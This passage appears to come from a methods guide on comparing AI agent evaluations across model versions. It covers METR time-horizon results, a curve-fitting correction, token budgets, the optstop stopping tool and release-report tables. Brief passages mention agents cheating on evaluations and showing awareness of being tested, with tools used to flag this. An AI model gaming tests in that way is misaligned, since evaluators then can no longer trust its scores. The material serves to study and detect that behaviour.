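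| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not reported | 320 |

On the new tasks, the software made almost no difference to the three models that METR tested in both Vivaria and Inspect. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 2.4 times in Vivaria and 1.6 times in Inspect, though chance may account for much of that gap. An evaluator without overlap runs might have compared Sonnet 4.5 in the old setup with Opus 4.5 in the new one and reported growth of 2.6 times.

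The new tasks mattered more than the software over longer periods. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold in the old series (5.4 to 138 minutes) and 61-fold in the new one (3.5 to 214 minutes). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Both figures are valid, but they measure progress on different mixtures of tasks, so a chart should not join the two series without a label.

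METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. It left out the rest because they were no longer available, would have needed a different harness, or had never been near the frontier. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it carried the old values into the long-term trend and marked them as such. It ran the first GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before their providers retired them, although only in the old software. An evaluator who learns that a model will be retired should likewise run it on any new tasks while it is still available, because an overlap run will be impossible afterwards.

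### METR's correction of March 2026

Past values can also be wrong because of a mistake in the analysis. METR summarises each model's results with the curve

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure contained a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat.

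The effect depends on the model's strength. If a strong model solves 80% of two-hour tasks, its success rate falls to 50% at 8 hours with β at 1, and at 11.3 hours with a flatter curve, where β is 0.8. For a weak model that solves 20% of the same tasks, the flatter curve lowers the 50% horizon from 30 minutes to 21. The mistake therefore tended to exaggerate the growth from weak models to strong ones. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

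The correction did not change any run's result. METR had kept those results, so it could repair the whole series by refitting the curves, which would not have been possible from the published horizons alone.

Mixing values from before and after the correction distorts comparisons. METR gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes in January, and Opus 4.6 one of 719 minutes after the correction, 2.2 times as long. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's value by the full 20%, Opus 4.6's horizon was 2.8 times as long on a like-for-like basis. METR's tracker separates Time Horizon 1.0 from 1.1 and lists the correction in a dated log, but both the January and the March values are labelled 1.1. Every published value should carry the version of the analysis as well as that of the task suite.

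A fitted summary can fall when performance improves. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. Plain pass rates for short, medium and long tasks are therefore worth publishing next to any such summary.

### Spending a limited budget

Few evaluators have the budget for long, repeated runs on every task. With a billion tokens per version, for example, an evaluator could run each of 100 tasks five times, with a limit of 1 million tokens per run, and use at most half the budget. The other half would cover ten runs of 50 million tokens each.

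The runs with small token budgets measure first submissions, retries and exploration. The long runs show whether more tokens let either version solve tasks that neither solved on the small budget. Ten runs can show that a success is possible but not how often it happens, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

Both versions need the same rule for distributing tokens across tasks. METR points out that giving every task the same budget measures something different from giving hard tasks more, even if the average budget is equal.

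An evaluator can also stop sampling once a score is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a free tool for this, optstop, which recalculates the uncertainty as results arrive, for single tasks and for groups of tasks. By default it uses a 97% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 97% probability under its statistical model. With a target width of 5 points, it stops when the score is known to about ±2.5 points. It also stops if the interval has almost stopped shrinking, even if it is still wider than the target, so the evaluator should report the final width. When the success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the target, to avoid stopping just before a rare success.

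Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten repetitions. It would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% overall, and by 59% to 84% in the settings with pass-or-fail scores. Scores changed by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. These were question-answering and writing benchmarks, so the savings may not carry over to agents. An evaluation with three runs per task also has far less room to cut trials.

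The tool is less suited to comparing versions than these figures suggest. Its precision target applies to one version's score. If two scores each have a margin of error of ±2.5 points, their difference has a margin of about ±3.5, which is larger than the gain from many releases. In a simulation, the tool's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. In the three settings with continuous scores, it stopped after 54 to 142 trials, too few to cover all 200 items. That is enough to estimate an average, but a task-by-task comparison would be missing some tasks.

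A sensible compromise is to complete a set number of runs on every task in the fixed panel and use optstop only to decide whether to run more. In shadow mode, optstop runs everything and reports what it would have skipped, so an evaluator can try it on one release without losing data.

Stopping an evaluation when the results look good makes a false gain more likely. If two versions are equally good and the evaluator applies an ordinary 5% significance test at five points, stopping at the first positive result, the chance of a false gain rises to about 14%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues) proposes sequential tests with criteria that depend on the purpose, such as ranking models or testing during development.

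### Choosing runs for human reading

Reading thousands of trajectories by hand is impractical. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its evaluations for cheating, it found manual review infeasible and used language models to read the logs instead. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible cheating, and several people then review the flagged runs.

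Several tools help with analysing agent logs. Inspect Scout, which AISI built with Meridian Labs, applies scanners to thousands of logs at once. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from AISI, lists scanners for refusals, awareness of being tested and calls to missing tools. AISI has also released Transect, which helps a reader follow an agent's work and check an interpretation against the log. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, can find behaviour that nobody thought to look for. *Analyzing long agent transcripts* describes a run in which GPT-4o, after repeated failures, began to write nonsense about "chestnut facts".

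People should read a random sample of runs from each version, to see what is typical, and a targeted sample of runs where problems are more common. For the targeted sample, Dubois and colleagues suggest runs of different lengths, tasks with mixed results, runs that hit a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. When versions are being compared, this sample should also include tasks that only one version solved. The readers should not know which version they are reading or which result the evaluator expects.

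The targeted sample can't be used directly to estimate how common something is. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 500 runs for blind repeats. A person reads 25 flagged runs and confirms 20, then reads 25 unflagged ones and finds one more. The raw share is 21 of 50, or 42%. Weighting each group by its size gives

50 × 20/25 + 450 × 1/25 = 58 runs

or 11.6%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged runs, where one case in 25 is compatible with almost none or with about 90 among the 450. Reading more unflagged runs would therefore improve the estimate most, although it feels like the duller use of time.

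### A one-page release report

The main part of the report can be a table like this one. The figures here are invented, for a fixed panel of 100 tasks and a rolling panel of 40, with five runs of each task. Shared tasks are those that both versions solved at least twice.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Difference (95% margin) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate, fixed panel | 61% | 67% | +6 points (±4) |
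| Pass rate, rolling panel | 38% | 45% | +7 points (±6) |
| First submission right, fixed panel | 48% | 54% | +6 points (±4) |
| First failures recovered, fixed panel | 25% | 28% | +3 points (±8) |
| Median tokens, shared tasks | 410,000 | 400,000 | −2% (±6%) |
| Retries per run, shared tasks | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.1 (±0.3) |
| Distinct files read, shared tasks | 7.1 | 7.3 | +0.2 (±0.6) |

The report lists the model identifiers, dates, settings and software versions above the table, with every change since the last report. Below the table, it lists the tasks on which the new version does clearly worse, the number of passes rejected for cheating and the number of runs that people read, and then states the claim. Here the claim would be that the new version solves more tasks directly, because first submissions improved while tokens and retries stayed flat.

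A measure counts as flat only if the interval rules out a change large enough to matter. A margin of ±6% on tokens is narrow enough for that, but with a margin of ±40% the evaluator would not know whether token use had changed.

### From pattern to claim

The next table assumes that both versions ran under the same conditions and that each difference is larger than its margin of error.

| Observed pattern | Permitted claim |
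| --- | --- |
| First-submission success rises; tokens and retries stay flat on shared tasks | More direct solving |
| Only the best-of-many score rises, and the agent submits more answers or uses more tokens | More search |
| A larger share of first failures is recovered with the same number of retries, and fresh starts do no better than before | Better recovery from failures |
| pass@5 rises; pass@1 stays flat | Wider reach, but less reliable success |
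| Pass rate stays flat; tokens fall on shared tasks | Better token efficiency |
| The agent reads more distinct files and the pass rate rises | Broader exploration and a higher score, but not that one caused the other |
| Fixed panel improves; rolling panel stays flat | A gain on the old tasks only, possibly from leaked answers |
| First-submission success, tokens, retries and reading all rise | A higher score, with no claim about how |
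| The setup changed and there are no overlap runs | No claim |

These claims describe how the new version's results differ. To say that a change in behaviour produced the gain, the evaluator still has to alter that behaviour in both versions and see whether the gap between their scores changes.

The last row is hard to accept when the score has risen a lot. Suppose the old version scored 60% last year and the provider has since retired it. The new version scores 75% in a new harness on a revised panel. The 15 points could come from the model, the harness, the tasks or a mixture, and more runs of the new version won't show how much each contributed. The report should give both scores with their setups, omit the 15-point difference, and start a new series at 75%.
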